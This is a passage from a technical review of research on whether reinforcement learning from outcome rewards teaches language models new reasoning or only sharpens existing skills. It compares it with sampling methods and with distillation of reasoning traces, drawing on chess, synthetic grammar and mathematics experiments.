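The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase of about a third of the gain from training. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model uses "Wait" often, so the benefit must depend on where the word appears.

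Zhang, Lu and colleagues also measured success over many attempts, with 512 per problem for each of the two models and 256 for the combination. The table gives the percentage of the AIME problems solved.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
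| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

As Yue and colleagues also found, the base model catches up with the trained one, but here it does so only at 256 attempts. With that many attempts, the combination outperforms the trained model by a margin that is probably not due to chance, though its lead over the base model is less certain. Training therefore taught the model useful choices that its own pass@256 score did not reflect. The combination's output is also more varied than the trained model's, but the experiment does not establish that this explains its higher score.

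Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could not reach. The combination also needs more compute per attempt because it has to run both models at every step.

### A curriculum at the edge of the model's ability

Outcome training may fail to widen the range of problems a model can solve because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. If so, making those problems solvable should help. Cai and colleagues tested this with the curriculum described earlier. They trained each of five starting models for three rounds and evaluated the trained models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Some of the five had already learned from demonstrations, although the paper calls them all base models.

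Ordinary outcome training lowered the average score at 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 problems that their starting versions had not. The number of unsolved problems fell to 350, which implies that the trained models failed to solve 38 problems that their starting versions had solved.

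A gain at 256 attempts is the kind of evidence needed to show that a trained model solves problems its base model cannot, since sharpening alone would mostly help at small $k$. But the gain cannot be attributed to rewards alone, because each round began by training the model to imitate between 20 and 43 teacher traces. There was no run with the teacher traces alone, so the traces may have supplied the new solutions and outcome training may only have made them reliable. Cai and colleagues describe the method in roughly this way, saying that the teacher introduces patterns of reasoning and reinforcement learning consolidates them.

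The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. At 256 attempts, Cai and colleagues' starting model solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report 68.3% for theirs on four years of AIME combined. Cai and colleagues' model was still well below that after the curriculum, at 50.0% and 33.3%.

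The two studies may have used different model versions, prompts or length limits. But if the test setup prevented the starting model from showing what it could do, some of the 226 newly solved problems were not beyond it. Ordinary outcome training also raised Qwen3-8B's scores at 256 attempts on all three tests, by as much as 24.4 points on AIME 2025, where it did better than the curriculum. That would make sense if both kinds of training had mainly taught this model to handle the test setup.

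Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One table gives Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH-500 after the curriculum as 63.9%, while another gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported percentages correspond to 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper counts 86. The overall improvement does not depend on this discrepancy, because the percentages for all five models together correspond to a fall from about 545 unsolved problems to about 371.

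Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, train a model without an outside teacher. They show a copy of the model the correct answer to a training problem and ask it for reasoning that leads to that answer. They keep the successful attempts, put one in the copy's prompt, and train the model, which does not see that attempt, to match the copy's token probabilities. After ten hours of training on chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B improved from 41.5% to 82.9%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. In biology, the two methods were nearly equal, at 69.0% and 68.1%.

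The hint lets training continue on problems where every ordinary rollout would fail, and the model produces the solutions itself. But these scores are averages over 16 attempts, so they estimate the success rate of a single attempt. They do not show whether the method enabled the model to solve any problem it could not solve before.

### Sharpening without training

If outcome training only sharpens a base model, it might be possible to get the same results by sharpening the model directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without a verifier or any change to the weights. They sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

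$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^\alpha.$$

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a response can start with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has probability 0.06. B has only one continuation, so the complete response that starts with B has probability 0.4.

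With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening only the first choice gives A a probability of $0.6^4/(0.6^4+0.4^4) \approx 84\%$. Sharpening complete responses gives B a probability of $0.4^4/(0.4^4 + 10 \times 0.06^4) \approx 99.5\%$. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that sharpening complete responses favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

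Computing these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du instead use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method that repeatedly proposes changes to a response and accepts each one with a probability chosen so that the results approach the power distribution. They report that single responses sampled this way are as good as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes better.

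*Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution as the original method, but generates many responses in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster. It matched or exceeded the original's accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. These results confirm that the distribution can be sampled efficiently, but they do not show how close the method comes to outcome training.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the two directly, using a power of 4 and a maximum length of 8,192 tokens for both. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, in percent.

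| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |

Power sampling helped every model but produced only 18% to 27% of the gain from outcome training. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition almost doubled. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text can easily select it.

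Power sampling has therefore not matched outcome training on these models, although a different power or a larger length limit might give better results. This failure doesn't refute the view that outcome training sharpens the base model's distribution, because power sampling favours responses to which the base model assigns high probability, while the reweighting derived earlier favours those that earn a reward. The two favour the same responses only where the most probable reasoning is also correct, which is less likely on hard problems.

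### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (2026) also does without the usual training algorithm but does use rewards. Its method, RandOpt, makes many copies of a model and adds small random numbers to the weights of each. It then scores every copy on problems with known answers and keeps the best. The selected copies answer new questions by voting. A follow-up, *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), describes RandOpt as matching ordinary post-training for sufficiently large models.

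Random changes to a network would normally be useless or harmful. If a few of them make a model much better at a task, the model must already be very close to one that does the task well. *Neural Thickets* argues that networks specialized for particular tasks are common near a pretrained model's weights. Searching for them with random changes achieves almost nothing from an untrained network and works poorly with small pretrained models.

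This is evidence that training on text prediction supplies most of the reasoning ability, but RandOpt still depends on feedback on outcomes, because it uses the known answers to choose which copies to keep. It selects copies by their rewards instead of training a model gradually on rewards. The vote also helps, since it removes scattered errors even among copies of similar quality, so a fair comparison would apply voting to the conventionally trained model's answers too. Voting works best for questions with a single short answer and is hard to apply to a proof or a long program.

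Matching a trained model's accuracy also does not show that a method solves the same problems. *Neural Thickets* leaves open how far this method can go beyond the base model's abilities. The follow-up starts from the original finding, so it is not an independent check. It looks for a single strong copy, which would avoid running several for every question.

### The missing test on frontier models

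Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and their training was modest compared with what the leading companies now do. The closest to a frontier test is a preliminary result in the slides for Yue and colleagues' NeurIPS talk. They compared Magistral-medium with its base model and found the same pattern. Magistral-medium was close to the frontier in reasoning when it was released in June 2025. They limit their conclusion to current outcome training in the open-source community, and suggest that more varied tasks, larger models, better exploration and tool use might change it.

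Nobody appears to have published such a test on a frontier base model from 2026. It would require access to the model before and after outcome training, which outsiders rarely have. Without one, the evidence that outcome training adds few new solutions covers only smaller models and shorter training, and extending it to the strongest current systems is a guess.

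## Experiments in which the earlier training data are known

Experiments on models trained on web text cannot establish whether outcome training creates a new skill. If such a model fails at a problem 256 times and solves it after outcome training, the solution may have been missing before, or the model may already have been able to produce it with very low probability. The web text may even have contained it. Most reasoning traces also cannot be checked automatically at each step, so it is hard to say exactly what changed.

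Several groups therefore work in small settings where they choose or write the earlier training data. They know what the model has seen, and they can change the data and train again. In the cleanest settings, a program can also check every step.

### Chess, from human games to rewards

Shen and colleagues took the chess models described earlier, which had learned to predict human games, through two more stages. For the fine-tuning stage, they had a pretrained model with 200 million parameters play out possible continuations of about 33,000 puzzles. They merged each puzzle's continuations into a tree, wrote the tree out branch by branch as a reasoning trace, and added as the answer the continuation that a checker, such as the chess engine Stockfish, rated best. They fine-tuned models of every size on this one model's traces, which consist of chess moves without words.

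In the last stage, they used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The comparisons below start from the fine-tuned models, which had already learned something from the checker about which moves are good.

From 36 combinations of pretraining and outcome training, Shen and colleagues derived a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the resources spent:

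$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, and $L$ is its next-token loss on unseen human games after pretraining. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the amount of computation used for outcome training, with a reference level $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The first term, $f(L)$, is the value of $R$ when $C = C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is higher for models that predict human moves better. The second term adds $g(N,T)$ for every tenfold increase in $C$.

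Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of outcome training and also increases the gain from further outcome training. At the reference level, the models ranked almost exactly the same by score as by pretraining loss. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, ten times more pretraining data added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in outcome training, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

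The law predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The error was almost 5 points when all runs of the largest size, 680 million parameters, were left out. The law applies only before scores level off. Shen and colleagues could estimate the final ceiling that training on rewards could reach only for models with 20 million parameters. It ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles and was higher for models that imitated their training data better, as measured by pretraining loss.

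They also calculated what share of a fixed computing budget should go to outcome training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best measured results came from using 5% for outcome training at small budgets and 32% at large ones. Across model sizes, the best share under the fitted law rises from about 20% at budgets suited to a 50-million-parameter model to 28% at budgets suited to a 680-million-parameter model. The predicted score hardly changes near the optimum, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The law covers budgets up to $10^{21}$ operations, which is far too small to show how a leading company should divide its computing power.

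All of these results concern single attempts. The chance of success within 16 attempts rose during outcome training for the smallest model, but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. For the larger models, more pretraining could raise this chance further than outcome training with the same computing power. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with outcome-trained ones when they get many attempts.

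To test the law outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a language model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 copies during this training, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained it on mathematics problems with a reward. Copies with more pretraining again scored higher after outcome training and improved faster during it. These results support the scaling pattern in mathematics, though only at one model size. Because the scores are success rates for single attempts, they do not show whether any solutions were new.

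### What happened to individual moves

Chess positions have few legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could also measure how outcome training changed the probability of each one. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model, averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces per puzzle.

They first tested whether training had simply sharpened the fine-tuned policy by raising every probability to the same power, as in the sampling method of Karan and Du. After 750 training steps, the best single power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two policies. When each position could have its own power, the median share was 49%. This rules out uniform sharpening but not the reweighting by reward derived earlier, which can make a correct move more likely however improbable it was.

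Shen and colleagues then sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. Three kinds of change matter most:

- **Amplifying a preferred correct move.** The correct move was already among the model's three most probable moves and became more probable.
- **Raising a rare correct move.** The correct move had a probability below 5% and entered the top three.
- **Amplifying a wrong move.** The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had preferred became more probable.

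On easy puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often amplified rare correct moves, but also wrong ones. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and outcome training then made the correct one the most probable, although another wrong move still had substantial probability. This helps explain why pass@16 barely changed, since mistakes reinforced on some puzzles can offset solutions gained on others.

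A model may still sometimes play a move to which it gives a probability below 5%. Shen and colleagues treat eight moves as roughly a third of the legal moves in a typical puzzle position, so a player choosing at random would find the right one about 4% of the time. A model with that success rate would find the move at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, so raising the probability of a single such move is sharpening. As with the long solutions discussed earlier, the gain can still amount to new reasoning when a puzzle needs several such moves in a row, since finding three would take about 16,000 attempts on average. The result counts against the view that training only strengthens what the model already prefers, but it does not prove that training created anything new.

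The reasoning traces changed in a similar way. The models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves, and more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead and still rarely found long winning sequences.

### Combining functions that the model already knows

A stricter test needs a skill that the starting model almost never shows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such a test from 25 functions that change a string of letters. One function removes adjacent duplicate letters and another repeats the string, so applying them in turn to "hello" gives "helo" and then "helohelo".

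Yuan and colleagues gave the functions meaningless names and taught them to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first stage, the model solved problems with the function's definition provided. They then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions with the definition removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only names, and some problems applied one function to the result of another. They trained it on combinations from one group of functions and tested it on combinations from a separate group. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt.

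| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Imitation of the model's own successes on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Rewards on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Both the rewards and the practice on pairs of functions were necessary. Training with both also raised the success rate on combinations of four functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two.

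Yuan and colleagues then gave the models about 1,000 attempts at each problem, including problems that combined up to eight functions. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as sharpening would predict. On problems with five functions, a model trained with rewards on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with all the attempts. The larger lead is a net gain of about 64 problems out of 256, which is new reasoning by the definition used here. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested on problems that the base models could already solve, so training provided little incentive to learn a new skill.

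Outcome training may partly have undone a habit that the first stage of fine-tuning created. When given three functions, the starting model ignored the combination in more than half of its responses, for instance by analysing only one of the functions. Llama must have seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, but the first stage had then trained it only on single functions. After training with rewards on pairs, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong. It had clearly gained a skill that the fine-tuned model lacked, though the original Llama may have had some of it.

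Learning to combine string functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers. A model fine-tuned to solve Countdown with two numbers solved about 17% of the puzzles with three. Training with rewards on combining string functions raised this to 35%, without any outcome training on Countdown. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely. The model transferred a way of using basic skills, but it still had to learn the skills themselves by imitation.

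### Shortcuts that the base model never found

Llama's original training text is unknown. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on strings generated from an invented grammar. A rule might expand the letter b into "dff", and a contraction would turn "dff" back into b. During pretraining, the model saw long chains of these single steps.

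During outcome training, the model then received a long string and was rewarded for contracting it to the single letter from which it had been built. The model had to write out every step within 256 tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues graded the problems by how far the ordinary solution exceeded this limit. The solution fitted in grade 1, was one step too long in grade 2, and was four steps too long in grade 5. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 16 test problems per grade, the pretrained model solved 10 in grade 1, 3 in grade 2, 1 in grade 3 and none in grades 4 and 5. After outcome training on the first three grades, the model could reliably solve problems from the hardest grades within 16 attempts.

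The model did so by merging steps. If "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a, the model can rewrite "bae" as a in one step. No single step in pretraining did this. Because a program could check every rewrite, Abdulsalam and colleagues could follow the change over time. The model first became better at ordinary steps. Valid merged steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary ones by about iteration 12,500. The model then reused many of the same merged steps on later problems, so it was not relying on a lucky guess each time.

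The reward required only well-formed steps and the right final letter, so the model could also earn it with invalid rewrites. Imitating the model's own successes, which improved faster at first, did produce many of these, while GRPO kept them rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by GRPO's use of failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and a certain rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain it gives

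$$k^+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}-k^-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}=\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

The sum is positive only if the rewrite is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. GRPO makes the rewrite less likely, because 1/2 is smaller than 5/6. Imitating the two successes would copy the rewrite along with the useful steps around it.

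This is strong evidence of new reasoning under a fixed limit on length, since the pretraining data are known and the pretrained model found no solution to the 32 hardest problems. But those problems were hard because of the limit. With more room, the ordinary steps would lead to the answer, so the model discovered a more compact way of using rules it already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found short, valid solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. Qwen's pretraining data are unknown, so that result shows only that the effect is not confined to tiny models.

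### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of the training problems to see when such gains appear. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems, such as finding the number of animals in a zoo. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every reasoning step and the answer were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

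On problems with up to 10 operations, outcome training raised the success rate of a single attempt but never the rate of solving a problem within 128 attempts, whatever problems were used for outcome training. On longer problems, the success rate within 128 attempts rose by up to 42 percentage points. The best results came from outcome training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve. The benefit disappeared when the problems used for outcome training were too easy or too hard.

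Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies. In their account, ordinary mathematics and programming tests resemble the problems with up to 10 operations because web text covers them well, so outcome training mostly sharpens what the model can already do. Artificial tasks that web text barely covers leave the model more to learn. The explanation also fits how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The explanation still rests on an analogy, because nobody knows how well web text covers any particular test.

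The model also needed some exposure to the subject matter during pretraining. In another experiment, the pretraining data covered one kind of story thoroughly but included only two-operation problems about a second kind. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the data or less, outcome training did not extend the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, which is about 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems about the second kind.

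Zhang, Neubig and Yue also added a stage of *mid-training*, which is further text prediction on a narrower set of data, in this case problems similar to those later used in outcome training. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by outcome training did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than outcome training alone. Well-chosen imitation can therefore produce some of the improvement that people credit to rewards, and do so with less computation.

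Progress can also be abrupt. According to Shen and colleagues, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training failed outright on some problems but led to "grokking" on others, where performance jumped suddenly after a long period with little visible progress. Since training needs a first success, a model that jumps from a measured success rate of zero may have had a very small success rate that the tests missed, or may have gained one through practice on other problems.

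### Whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills

In these studies, a model needed basic skills before rewards could help it combine them, but the results differ on whether it also needed to have seen combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Outcome training on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but none if it had included only the separate parts, even though the model could solve each part.

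The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. However, Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which a model can sometimes get right by chance or with a little skill. In the algebra experiment, the shortest chains used in outcome training had three parts, and a model with no practice at chaining may never have earned a reward on them. Starting with easier chains might have removed the disagreement.

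Studies agree more closely that practice on separate skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models given outcome training on individual mathematical skills often had success rates above 69% on those skills, but mostly failed when one problem required two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same gap, and also found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills. It recommends training on problems with several dependent steps, such as a series of software calls in which each result determines the next call.

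*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this idea to ordinary language models by joining existing problems so that the answer to one appears in the next. After training on pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 78% and 58%, respectively. These are averages over single attempts, and the larger models could already solve most of the chains without this training, so the gains may be sharpening, meaning that the models more reliably solve problems they could already solve some of the time.

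The structure of a solution also affects how well models learn it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models through outcome training on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and to build trees with unfamiliar shapes. They mastered shallow, balanced trees such as (3 + 4) × (5 − 2) before deep, one-sided ones. They remained unreliable on right-leaning trees, such as 3 + (4 × (5 − 2)), and did worse on these than on other trees of the same depth. This dependence on shape suggests that the models had not learned a general ability to combine calculations.

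### Longer chains of medical facts

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, studied the question in medicine. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between two things, such as a disease and one of its symptoms. Following one link is a *hop*, so going from a symptom to a disease to a drug takes two hops. They used a language model to turn paths through a medical graph into multiple-choice questions. They then trained Qwen3 14B on questions of one to three hops, using 19,660 for fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning, and tested it on questions of up to five hops. They report that it did much better than larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the hardest questions.

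They conclude that the model learns facts from fine-tuning and learns to connect them from rewards. In an earlier test with the 8-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning without fine-tuning improved on the starting model but did not consistently beat fine-tuning alone, which supports the claim about fine-tuning.

The second half is harder to attribute to outcomes, because the reward also depended on how many of the things on the correct path the model mentioned in its reasoning. The reward therefore guided the reasoning itself, much as a demonstration would. A correct answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1, while mentioning everything on the path earned up to 1.5. Before a penalty for repetition, a wrong answer that mentioned the whole path scored 0.5, more than a correct answer that mentioned none of it.

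Repeated attempts could not easily show whether the longer chains were new to the model either, because each question has four options and 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Qwen's pretraining text may also contain many of the medical connections that the longer questions require.

### How far small settings can be trusted

The controlled experiments give clear results because researchers create the gap in the model's abilities themselves. They leave longer problems out of pretraining, check that the model fails at them, and show that rewards can teach it to solve them. A model trained on trillions of tokens from the web has already seen people combine skills in many ways, so its remaining gaps may be much smaller, or may be in places nobody has identified. The experiments establish that outcome training can produce new combinations of skills, but not how much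 of the progress in commercial models comes from this.

The tasks are also unusually well defined. The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle has one accepted solution, and reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn that their numbers describe this setting and are not predictions for language models. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the skills used in real reasoning have less clear boundaries than string functions do.

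Some of the tasks also remove the hardest part of combining ideas, which is finding the right combination. A string problem written as f(g(x)) specifies which functions to use and in what order, so the model only has to apply them. Countdown and the grammar task require the model to find the combination itself, but from a handful of numbers or a fixed list of rules. A mathematician looking for a proof must choose from thousands of known results without being told which are relevant, and may need one that nobody has proved yet.

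## Copying reasoning traces compared with training on outcomes

A model might learn to combine skills by copying, even if rewards can also teach this. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that had learned to reason by distillation. It fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. These models are the most direct challenge to the second thesis, that imitation alone leaves a gap in reasoning.

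*DeepSeek-R1* compares two models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained to imitate samples from R1. The other, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, was trained on outcomes for more than 10,000 steps, using problems in mathematics, programming and science. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, in a single attempt unless stated otherwise.

| Test | Imitated R1 | Trained on outcomes |
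|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The imitator's lead on AIME barely shrank when each model's final answer was the most common of 64 attempts, so random errors do not explain the lead. Copying reasoning traces also worked at model sizes where outcome training had failed. DeepSeek's early attempts at outcome training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME.

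The comparison favours the model trained on copied traces in one respect, because its teacher had 671 billion parameters. Training a student on traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Zero would separate the effect of copying from the effect of a much larger teacher, but DeepSeek's comparison does not include such a student.

### A thousand traces or fewer

Other groups soon found that a model could improve greatly by copying far fewer traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to write a trace for each. They chose 1,000 that were difficult and varied, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500. Only 53.6% of the traces were correct, so the model must have learned something from them other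 than right answers.

They raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, by blocking the end of the model's reasoning and adding the word "Wait", a method they call *budget forcing*. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had made a base model worse by forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned how to continue after the word, although the word was also added at a more sensible point.

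In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 800 traces. They kept only problems that DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved in one to three of 32 attempts. They then ranked solutions from R1 and two other reasoning models using a formula that favoured length and words such as "check" and "perhaps". The table compares the result with fine-tuning the same model on much larger sets.

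| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| NuminaMath, worked solutions | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| OpenThoughts, traces from R1 | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the starting model already has the knowledge it needs, and that a few good demonstrations show it how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. If so, text prediction supplies most of the reasoning, and both copying and rewards mainly bring it out.

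But neither experiment started from a base model. Hu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had probably already gone through some reinforcement learning. They therefore fine-tuned the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on one R1 response to each of 920 past AIME problems, including responses with wrong answers. They compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained on outcomes, starting from the same base model. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in two competitions held after R1's release, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT).

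| Model | Training problems | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 8 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt | HMMT, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 8.3 | 27.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| SimpleRL (outcomes) | 8,000 | 10.2 | 28.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| DAPO (outcomes) | 17,000 | 32.9 | 51.7 | 13.8 | 28.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (outcomes) | 57,000 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 20.9 | 38.3 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

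Copying needs so few problems partly because each one provides much more information. A verifier only establishes whether a rollout succeeded, while a trace gives the student a token to learn from at each of several thousand positions. The distilled model also wrote longer responses, which may account for some of its lead. It averaged about 15,000 tokens on AIME 2025, compared with 9,500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 6,600 for DAPO.

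Small sets of traces work much less well for small models. According to *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the 1,000 s1 traces solved 10% of AIME problems, while DeepSeek's distilled model of that size solved 37%. The number of traces may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek's model started from a different version of Qwen2.5, one specialised in mathematics. *LIMR* (2025) found that outcome training on 1,389 well-chosen problems can work better than fine-tuning for smaller models when data is limited.

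Careful selection of traces may also matter less than the first results suggested. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces labelled low quality scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 66.7% on GPQA, compared with 40.0% and 53.5% when trained on the LIMO set.

These limits make it unlikely that reasoning is latent in every pretrained model. A small model may lack some of the steps shown in the traces, and if so, a thousand examples are too few to teach them. At 32 billion parameters, the benefit of more traces is less clear. The model trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples scored higher than s1 on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, but it beat LIMO only on AIME 2024, by 72.6% to 63.3%. LIMO scored slightly higher on MATH-500 and clearly higher on GPQA, by 70.7% to 62.1%.

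### Whether copying teaches or only elicits

As of October 2026, researchers still disagreed about what a model learns from reasoning traces. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on both sides.

Some evidence suggests that a model trained on reasoning traces mainly learns a format. Yang and colleagues substantially improved a model's reasoning with only ten examples whose content they had corrupted. Li and colleagues found that disrupting the structure of traces did more harm than corrupting their content. These results resemble the gains from random rewards described earlier. If a model can already solve many problems when it works at length, almost anything that prompts it to work at length will raise its score.

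Other results suggest that copying reasoning traces can give a model new abilities. Several studies, including one by Yue and colleagues, found that distillation lets a model solve problems that its base model had not solved despite many attempts. Yao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on traces could combine simple skills to solve problems more complex than those in their training data. To test whether their distilled model had learned only a manner of speaking, Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented it from writing words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Its scores fell but remained comparable, and it expressed doubt and changed direction in other ways.

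These findings can all be true, because the effect of copying traces depends on what the traces contain and what the student could already do. A model fine-tuned only on the shortest correct solutions does not learn to backtrack, according to work that Yu and colleagues cite. Like the kart-racing recordings, these solutions contain no mistakes to recover from. Keeping some wrong steps in the traces may help the student learn to check and correct its work.

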